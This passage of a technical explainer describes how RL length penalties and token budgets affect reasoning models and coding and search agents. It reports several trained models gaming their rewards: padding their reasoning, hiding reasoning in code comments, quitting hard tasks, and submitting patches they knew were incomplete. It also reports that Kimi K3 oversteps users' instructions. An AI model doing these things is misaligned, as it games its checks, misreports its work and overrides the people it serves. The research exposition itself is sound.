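$$r = r_{\text{base}} - \alpha\, p_q \left[\frac{\ell - b_q}{\ell_{\max} - b_q}\right]_0^1$$

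where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary reward, $p_q$ is the share of current attempts that are correct, $\ell_{\max}$ is the maximum length and $\alpha$ sets the largest possible penalty. The brackets limit the fraction to between 0 and 1, so an answer within the budget costs nothing.

Suppose the budget is 8,000 tokens, the maximum is 32,000 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. An answer of 20,000 tokens is halfway between the budget and the maximum. It loses about 0.22 in reward if 14 of 16 attempts are correct, but only about 0.03 if two are. If every attempt fails, there is no penalty, so a short wrong answer earns no more than a long one. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1 and the ordinary reward is 0 or 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one.

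DLER has a simpler version. During 150 extra training steps, it lowered the limit to 2,000 tokens for problems the model solved more than half the time and kept it at 4,000 for the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers became about 10% shorter on average. Its AIME accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.9%, while its other scores barely changed.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use length itself as a sign of difficulty. Their reward for a correct answer is

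$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\ell^{\gamma}}$$

and a wrong answer earns 0. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, cutting an answer from 600 tokens to 300 raises the reward by about 0.07, while cutting one from 10,000 to 7,000 raises it by less than 0.01. The method subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so small differences stay small. Standardizing the lengths within each group would remove this advantage, because the spread would then be the same for easy and hard problems.

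Ling and colleagues compared their rule with a penalty that does standardize lengths. They trained a 7-billion-parameter R1 model on grade-school problems only.

| Test | Before training | Standardized penalty | Ling and colleagues' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.6%, 1,629 tokens | 89.2%, 226 tokens | 90.1%, 218 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.4%, 4,141 tokens | 90.7%, 2,329 tokens | 91.3%, 1,906 tokens |
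| AIME 2024 | 54.7%, 12,816 tokens | 48.7%, 9,721 tokens | 55.7%, 9,056 tokens |

The standardized penalty lowered AIME accuracy by six points, while their penalty did not lower it. Their penalty did slightly reduce accuracy on the two easier tests, where it shortened answers most. Length is an imperfect sign of difficulty, though, because a rambling answer to an easy problem gets the same leniency as an answer that needs to be long.

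### Alternating between a budget and free length

Even with a well-chosen budget, a model may learn a habit that is hard to undo. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a later report from Moonshot, describes "length-overfitting", in which models trained under rigid budgets often can't make use of extra tokens and continue to cut their reasoning short on hard problems.

Moonshot's remedy, called Toggle, switches between two phases every $m$ training steps. In the free phase, a correct answer earns the full reward at any length up to the maximum. In the budget phase, a correct answer that exceeds the problem's length budget earns nothing, but only if the model's average accuracy on that problem has reached a set threshold. Moonshot calculates this budget once, at the start of training, as a percentile of the lengths of correct answers.

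When Moonshot applied Toggle to its model K2 Thinking, answers became 25% to 30% shorter on average with almost no loss of performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations decreased substantially. After training only on mathematics and programming, the model also wrote shorter answers to science and general-knowledge questions, with slightly lower accuracy. The reported comparison is with the model before this training, so it doesn't show how much the free phases helped. Measuring that would require a second model trained under the budget throughout.

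*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* also alternates between phases with and without its penalty, but the penalty increases smoothly as an answer goes further over the token budget. An answer one token over loses almost nothing, whereas under Toggle it can lose the entire reward. The developers report higher accuracy with fewer tokens on six benchmarks, but they only report results for the whole reinforcement learning process, so it is unknown how much the alternating penalty contributed.

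### When a penalty leads to more thinking

In mathematics, the main worry is that a length penalty will cut useful reasoning, but in open-ended tasks such as writing and conversation, leaving out the penalty can do more harm because learned reward models tend to favour long responses. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of mathematics, science and open-ended requests, using a reward model to score the open-ended answers. Without a length penalty, the models padded their open-ended answers, which grew rapidly while the thinking before them stayed about the same length.

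The researchers applied a penalty with the same shape as *DAPO*'s to the difference in length between the answer and the thinking. It starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the thinking and reaches its maximum when the answer is 2,048 tokens longer. A separate penalty applies to answers longer than 1,024 tokens.

If a model writes a 1,500-token answer after 500 tokens of thinking, it receives a penalty of about 0.32 for the 1,000-token difference and 0.375 for the length of the answer. The reward doubles both penalties, so the total deduction is about 1.4. If the model thinks for 1,000 tokens before the same answer, the penalty for the difference disappears and the total falls to 0.75. The model can therefore reduce its penalty by writing more text in its thinking.

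With these penalties, an 8-billion-parameter model's thinking and answers grew longer together, and its answers were shorter than without the penalties. Zeng and colleagues compare only lengths in this test, so it doesn't show how much the penalties improved answer quality.

The penalties also weren't enough to control length on their own. When the researchers trained a model only on open-ended requests with the penalties, both its thinking and its answers grew abnormally long after about 50 steps, and they stopped the run at around 150. The reward included no score for the thinking, so the model could avoid the penalty by padding both the thinking and the answer.

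## How penalties and limits on length shape long agentic episodes

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a hard task and still fail. If the developer penalizes length, the agent receives a smaller penalty when it fails quickly, which it can do by giving up. A length penalty that would trim a few thousand tokens from a mathematical solution can therefore teach an agent not to attempt long tasks.

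### When quitting earns more than trying

Suppose an agent can either make 200 tool calls and have a 10% chance of solving a task, or quit after 5 calls and have no chance. Solving the task gives a reward of 1, and the developer subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each call.

If the penalty applies to every attempt, the average reward is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.10 for trying and −0.005 for quitting, so training favours quitting. If the penalty applies only to successes, the average reward is 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 for trying and 0 for quitting. A third option is to penalise every attempt but add a smaller penalty for each additional call than for the one before. The coding agent Composer 2 has a penalty of this kind, and the last row of the table uses its formula with made-up settings.

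| Penalty | Trying | Quitting | Success rate above which trying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same charge for every call | −0.10 | −0.005 | 19.5% |
| Same charge, successes only | 0.08 | 0 | 0% |
| Charge that shrinks with each call | 0.074 | −0.003 | 2.3% |

If every call carries the same penalty, the agent has to succeed about one time in five before 200 calls are worth making. It may never reach that rate, because an agent that quits doesn't produce the successes it would learn from. The developer may also miss the problem, since the average reward rises from −0.10 to −0.005 as the agent gives up.

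Comparing attempts within a group, as GRPO does, doesn't remove the incentive to keep failed attempts short. If eight independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time. When they all fail and a length penalty applies to every attempt, training reinforces the shortest failures.

The table makes the shrinking charge look slightly better than it should, because that charge is lower than the flat one at every length. But the result holds even if the developer raises the shrinking charge until the total for five calls is 0.005 under both rules. The total for the full 200 calls is then about 0.045, and trying still earns about 0.055.

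### Composer 2's curve

Cursor wanted Composer 2, released in March 2026, to answer easy requests quickly and think longer about hard ones. Its penalty is

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ measures the length of the episode, and $k$ and $q$ control how the curve bends. If $q$ is 0, the penalty is a straight line. As $q$ approaches 1, it approaches a logarithm, and above 1 it levels off, so that no episode can lose more than a fixed amount.

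With the settings in the example ($k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$), the formula becomes $2(\sqrt{1+x} - 1)$. The first call then adds about 12 times as much to the penalty as the 200th. Cursor reasons that extra effort is more noticeable on a task that needs a few tool calls than on one where the agent might make hundreds. But the formula depends only on length, so an agent that makes many unnecessary calls on an easy task also gets a smaller penalty for each later call.

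Cursor doesn't measure length in tokens alone. Its $x$ is a weighted sum of:

- the tokens in the model's thinking, its tool calls, the tools' outputs and the final message
- the number of tool calls
- the number of turns

An agent that reads five files one at a time uses five turns. If it requests all five at once, it makes the same number of calls and reads the same text in one turn, so it receives a smaller penalty. Cursor reports that the penalty led the model to make several tool calls in parallel.

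During training, the model also began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to ignore every tool except the terminal. Cursor watched for such behaviour and occasionally added rewards to correct it. It also rewarded good coding style and communication, and penalized poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

The length penalty could encourage these comments if its weighted sum gives less weight to a token in a tool call than to a token of thinking. The model could then lower its penalty by thinking in the code it writes. Cursor doesn't attribute the comments to the penalty.

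When an episode outgrows the context window, Composer 2 summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary, several times if necessary. Every token the model writes, including those in the summaries, gets the episode's final reward. Training therefore reinforces summaries that preserve what the agent needs and discourages those that lose it. In Cursor's experiments, this method produced fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate prompt for compressing the history.

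Summaries also reduce the number of episodes that reach the maximum length. Cursor tried overlong masking but decided against it after seeing no benefit in small experiments, so episodes that still reach it count in training like any other.

Cursor also shifts towards harder tasks as training goes on, judging difficulty partly by how many turns and thinking tokens earlier attempts took. The agent therefore faces more long episodes once it has learned to handle shorter ones. This complements the penalty because long attempts are less likely to fail by the time they become common.

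### Charging only for success

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, describe a coding agent with 4 billion parameters from Microsoft Research. Its penalty applies only to attempts that solve the task and finish normally. An attempt in which the agent generates $n$ tokens earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & n > N \end{cases}$$

where $N$ is a free allowance and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the allowance is 10,000 tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Going from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 costs 0.14, while going from 40,000 to 50,000 costs 0.04. As with Composer 2, extra work costs less as the episode gets longer.

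A failed attempt always earns 0, so the agent can't gain by failing sooner. If the agent solves the task but runs into a limit on context, turns, tokens per turn or time, it earns 0.5. For example, it might fix a bug and then keep testing until it runs out of turns. Counting that attempt as a failure would discourage the fix along with the pointless testing, and masking it would teach the agent nothing. A reward of 0.5 still favours the fix over a failure, but the agent earns more if it stops before reaching a limit, unless the penalty for a completed attempt exceeds 0.5.

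Kim and colleagues first discard groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, so dividing by the group's standard deviation does not amplify small length penalties. Length affects the update only when attempts in the group also differ in success.

The agent trained in five rounds, each with new tasks matched to its current ability, and the length penalty was added only in the third. By then the agent's reasoning had become much longer, which made training expensive, and versions that produced very long attempts were harder to improve. The penalty limited this growth without noticeably reducing performance. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 53.1% in the first two rounds and to 61.5% by the end. The later gains also reflect new tasks, so they don't show that the penalty helped, but it didn't stop the agent from improving.

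There is little sign that FrogNano learned to give up on tasks. Kim and colleagues classified only 7% of its failures on SWE-bench Verified as stopping too early, and more than 90% as mistakes in reasoning. The agent sometimes submitted a patch it had acknowledged was incomplete, often after judging the task too hard, but these late failures were the rarest kind.

By the end of training, the agent had lost the habit of making parallel tool calls, which Cursor's penalty encouraged, and made them only 1.71% of the time. The penalty used here counts only the tokens the agent writes, not turns or tool outputs, so it gives the agent little reason to combine calls. When the researchers trained the agent further on attempts that combined calls, the average solution took 36.6 steps instead of 53.5, but the success rate fell to 59.6%.

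Even a penalty on successes can discourage useful work if it is too large. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a correct but long attempt can earn less than its group's average reward. Suppose two attempts solve a task quickly and earn 0.95 each, a third solves it after a long search and earns 0.5, and a fourth fails and earns 0. The average is 0.6, so training makes the long search less likely even though it worked. If the long search were the only success, the average would be 0.125 and training would make the search more likely.

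Comparing attempts within a group therefore makes such a penalty more lenient on hard tasks, where no shorter attempt succeeds. However, an agent that learns not to search on easy tasks may also stop searching on tasks that need it. In the same paper's experiments, a small model learned to query an external tool repeatedly under all three penalties tested, although its initial training examples contained only single queries. The two larger penalties shifted it toward shallower queries.

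### Charging for bad tool calls

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes agents trained without a penalty on length itself. The researchers trained separate versions of a 375-billion-parameter model for different kinds of work and later merged them. In agentic tasks, they deducted between 0.05 and 0.3 from the reward for tool calls that were malformed, named a tool that didn't exist or repeated an earlier call. A long episode received no deduction if its calls had none of these faults.

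The deduction applied only to correct attempts in search and general tool use, but to every attempt in knowledge work, such as producing documents from a set of files. It doesn't create the same incentive to quit as a penalty on every call, because an agent can avoid the deduction by making its calls correctly.

The agents quickly learned to avoid the penalties. The share of knowledge-work episodes containing a malformed call or a call to a nonexistent tool fell from 32.2% to almost zero within about 30 training steps. The reward after deductions rose from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the task reward alone rose from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the apparent improvement therefore came from avoiding penalties.

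| Kind of work | Task reward, start to end | Tokens per episode, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 69.3% to 80.3% | 27,100 to 35,900 |
| Tool use | 47.3% to 53.0% | 10,700 to 18,300 |
| Search | 55.4% to 61.8% | 53,700 to 62,000 |

Episodes grew longer in all three areas. In knowledge work, the number of turns fell from 20.0 to 14.1, but the turns got longer. In tool use, the number of turns rose from 13.4 to 19.3. In search, tools supplied about 84% of the text in an episode, so the growth was mostly retrieved material rather than reasoning. These trends may overstate the change, because long episodes take longer to finish and tend to appear in later batches.

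The search agent also ran out of context more often, in 22.4% of episodes, up from 14.3%. The researchers masked these episodes, so training didn't discourage the agent from running out of context. They also left the masked episodes out of the average reward in the table. If they had counted these episodes as failures, the search agent's score would have barely risen, from 47.6% to 47.9%. The agent got better at the tasks it finished but finished a smaller share of tasks, which supports Cursor's decision not to mask.

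*K2-Horizon* also identifies a hidden pressure towards short episodes. Long episodes with many tool calls are more likely to end in a server crash or another technical failure. Removing only the failed attempts would leave unusually short ones and bias the baseline, so the developers discarded the whole group whenever one of its attempts failed this way.

### Budgets that shrink during training

Moonshot AI took a stricter approach with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each training problem had a token budget, and any attempt that exceeded it received a reward of −1. Moonshot began reinforcement learning with the largest budget and gradually reduced it to produce models that worked with less effort.

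*Kimi K3* (2026) describes this training as covering general, agentic and coding tasks, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot trained one model for each of the nine combinations, then combined them by having a final model learn from all nine. A user who wants a quick answer can therefore choose a lower effort level, and the pressure to be brief doesn't have to apply to the most capable setting.

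The −1 is much harsher than Moonshot's earlier Toggle method, under which an answer over budget earned 0 at worst. Under K3's rule, even a success over budget earns less than a failure within it. Suppose an attempt that stays within budget has a 10% chance of success, and the agent can quit at once for a reward of 0. If $o$ is the chance of going over budget, trying earns

$$0.1\,(1-o) - o$$

which is positive only if $o$ is below about 9%. If going over budget earned 0 instead of −1, trying would always be at least as good as quitting. Starting with the largest budget reduces this danger, because the agent can learn to solve tasks before overruns become common.

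In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared K3's rule with nine others. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps on which CANOPY trained, and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. The budget limited turns, tool calls or tokens, depending on the experiment, and the agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn.

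The table shows six of the rules. For each budget, the researchers found the rule that solved the most tasks within it. The last column shows how far each rule fell short of that best result, averaged across budgets.

| Training rule | Average gap to the best result, in points |
|---|---|
| Learned penalty for going over, plus a charge for the amount | 2.92 |
| No reward if the attempt goes over budget | 3.33 |
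| Charge for every unit from the first action | 3.75 |
| −1 if the attempt goes over budget (K3's rule) | 6.00 |
| Stop the attempt at the budget | 7.56 |
| Charge only for the amount over budget | 14.01 |

K3's rule generally produced the agents most likely to finish within budget on their own, but they solved fewer tasks than agents that received a reward of 0 for going over. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsh penalty made K3's agents hesitant near the limit. The comparison doesn't test K3's full method, which lowers the budget gradually and trains a separate model for each effort level.

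In the agent experiments, stopping every attempt at the budget worked less well than letting it continue with no reward, although DLER had obtained good results on single answers by cutting attempts off. An attempt that ran past the budget gave the model more to learn from, because its late actions received a negative advantage whenever another attempt in the group succeeded in time. Cutting attempts off did make training faster.

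The gentlest rule, an adaptation of *DAPO*'s penalty, did worst. Under this rule, a success just over budget loses very little reward. That is reasonable if the developer only wants to discourage long attempts, but the test counted any success over budget as a failure.

The penalty that applied from the first action did better than the quitting example would suggest, probably because the tasks weren't hopeless. Even before training, the larger model solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 turns. Quitting is attractive only when success is so rare that the expected penalty outweighs the expected reward. The differences among the top three rules are small, and each setting used only one random seed, so the experiment doesn't establish which is best.

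The budgets also encouraged parallel tool calls. All agents received instructions to combine calls where possible, but an agent trained only on task success still made about one call per turn. Three agents trained with budget rules made about 1.9 calls per turn when they had 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. This is better evidence than Cursor's report that a penalty on turns teaches agents to combine calls, because it includes agents trained without such a penalty.

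DeepSeek also penalizes length from the start of training V4.1-Flash, according to Lamb and colleagues. The model accepts an effort value, and the public service offers 50, 75 and 100 as its low, high and maximum settings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy on reasoning and software tasks rises steadily with effort, with most of the gain in the low to middle range. Some developers have not relaxed length penalties for agents, and some now use them to offer several levels of effort.

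### When the limit is too tight

A limit on length can change an agent's behaviour even when the reward favours longer work. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, trained a 9-billion-parameter search agent with a bonus for using tools. Their search engine was sensitive to wording, so the agent often had to try several names or phrasings before it found the right page. The bonus is

$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N_{\text{tool}},\; 0.15)\; R_{\text{acc}}$$

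where $N_{\text{tool}}$ is the number of tool calls and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for the answer, from 0 to 0.9. A fully correct answer after 10 calls earns a bonus of 0.045, and one after 30 or more earns 0.135. A wrong answer earns no bonus, however many searches the agent made.

The judge grades answers on a five-level scale, from wrong to fully correct, and the bonus is too small to lift an answer above one with a higher grade. For example, an answer worth half marks earns at most about 0.52, while one worth three-quarters earns at least 0.675. Separate penalties discourage invalid tool calls and repeated content.

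However, the training algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which can amplify a small bonus just as it amplifies a small length penalty. When every attempt is fully correct, the agent may learn to make up to 30 calls on questions it could answer with five.

Nong and colleagues trained the agent with context limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. They also tested keeping only the five most recent tool outputs in full and replacing older ones with a short marker. The agent's reasoning and tool calls always stayed in the context.

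| Agent | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| 128,000 tokens, older outputs removed | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| 128,000 tokens, all outputs kept | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| 64,000 tokens, older outputs removed | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

With the lower limit, the agent did less than half as well as the untrained model on all three tests. During training, its attempts kept hitting the limit, then their length and the number of tool calls fell sharply, and the reward fell almost to zero. In the end, it gave a valid answer only 67% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the agent with the higher limit.

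The agent therefore stopped using its tools even though the reward included a bonus for using them. The bonus couldn't help because it depended on the agent giving an answer, and many attempts ended before it could. A developer who sees shorter episodes and fewer tool calls could mistake this collapse for efficiency, but checking the success rate as well would reveal the difference.

When the limit was higher and older outputs were removed, the agent made 54.9 tool calls on average. The bonus stops growing after 30 calls, so it can't explain all of them. The agent that kept every output had the same bonus and made only 29.5 calls. Room in the context seems to have mattered more than the bonus, though none of these comparisons isolates the bonus's effect.

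Although the agent made more tool calls after training, it generated fewer tokens, about 6,100 per episode compared with 9,900 before. A penalty on generated tokens would therefore have been smaller for the trained agent, while a penalty on tool calls might have discouraged the searches it needed.

### Extra turns that a penalty can't repair

Episodes can also be long because the agent has lost information. *LEXIHORIZON* reports 55 episodes in which removing old tool outputs also removed evidence for the answer. In 44 of them, the agent could still use the evidence because it had already recorded it in its reasoning. The other 11, in which the evidence was lost, all had more than 40 tool calls.

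An agent in this position has to repeat a search or answer without the evidence. Penalizing the repeated search doesn't restore the evidence and could push the agent towards guessing. Composer 2's approach addresses the cause more directly by applying the final reward to the summaries too, so training can teach the agent what to write down.

An awkward interface can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues first gave FrogNano's base model a complicated file editor and a special action for finishing. About 96% of its attempts reached the turn limit, often because the model never submitted its work. When they switched to simpler tools and let any response without a tool call end the episode, the success rate rose from 8.3% to 37.2% before any training. A larger model scored 66.5% with both interfaces, so the problem was specific to the small one. A length penalty would have had little effect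 in the original set-up, since so few attempts finished successfully.

Sometimes the agent gets stuck, so Nong and colleagues discard a search that has grown too long without an answer and restart from the original question, up to a set number of times. Only calls in the remaining attempt count toward the bonus. Restarting frees the agent from a wrong idea about the answer, but it also loses anything useful the agent had found.

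*K2-Horizon* reports that long agentic training made its small models prone to repeating themselves endlessly. The developers collected examples of these loops and trained the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models to prefer a different continuation at the point where a loop began. This removed almost all runaway outputs and left scores on standard tests about the same. Performance improved most on agentic tasks, because a single endless response can stall a whole episode. A general length penalty would also discourage loops, but it would penalize useful long work at the same rate.

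### The case for being strict

Leniency has drawbacks, because an agent that always works to the limit takes longer to train and its users pay for every call. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, telling an agent its budget wasn't enough to keep it within that budget. Untrained models often went over, as did models trained only on task success, which also used about the same amount however large the budget was. The developers could have enforced the limit from outside, but an agent that doesn't plan for a limit may be cut off before it finishes its work.

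The returns from longer episodes can also diminish quickly. *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional work on a desktop computer, tested Kimi K2.6 with up to 300 steps per task. The agent had completed 17.0% of tasks by step 25 and 34.3% by step 100. Continuing to step 300 added only 13 more tasks, four of them after step 150 and none after step 200. This is one model on one benchmark, and an agent trained for longer episodes might use the extra steps better. But with this agent, a developer who did not penalize length would spend compute on the last 100 steps of every unfinished attempt without completing any more tasks.

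An agent's persistence can be unwelcome even when it completes the task. Moonshot's launch announcement for K3 (Kimi, 2026) lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations and attributes it to training that emphasized long and difficult tasks. When K3 meets a minor obstacle or an ambiguous request, it may make decisions the user didn't expect instead of stopping to ask. K3's token budgets don't prevent this, because an agent can overstep its instructions well within budget. Moonshot advises users who need the agent to stay within certain boundaries to spell them out in its instructions.
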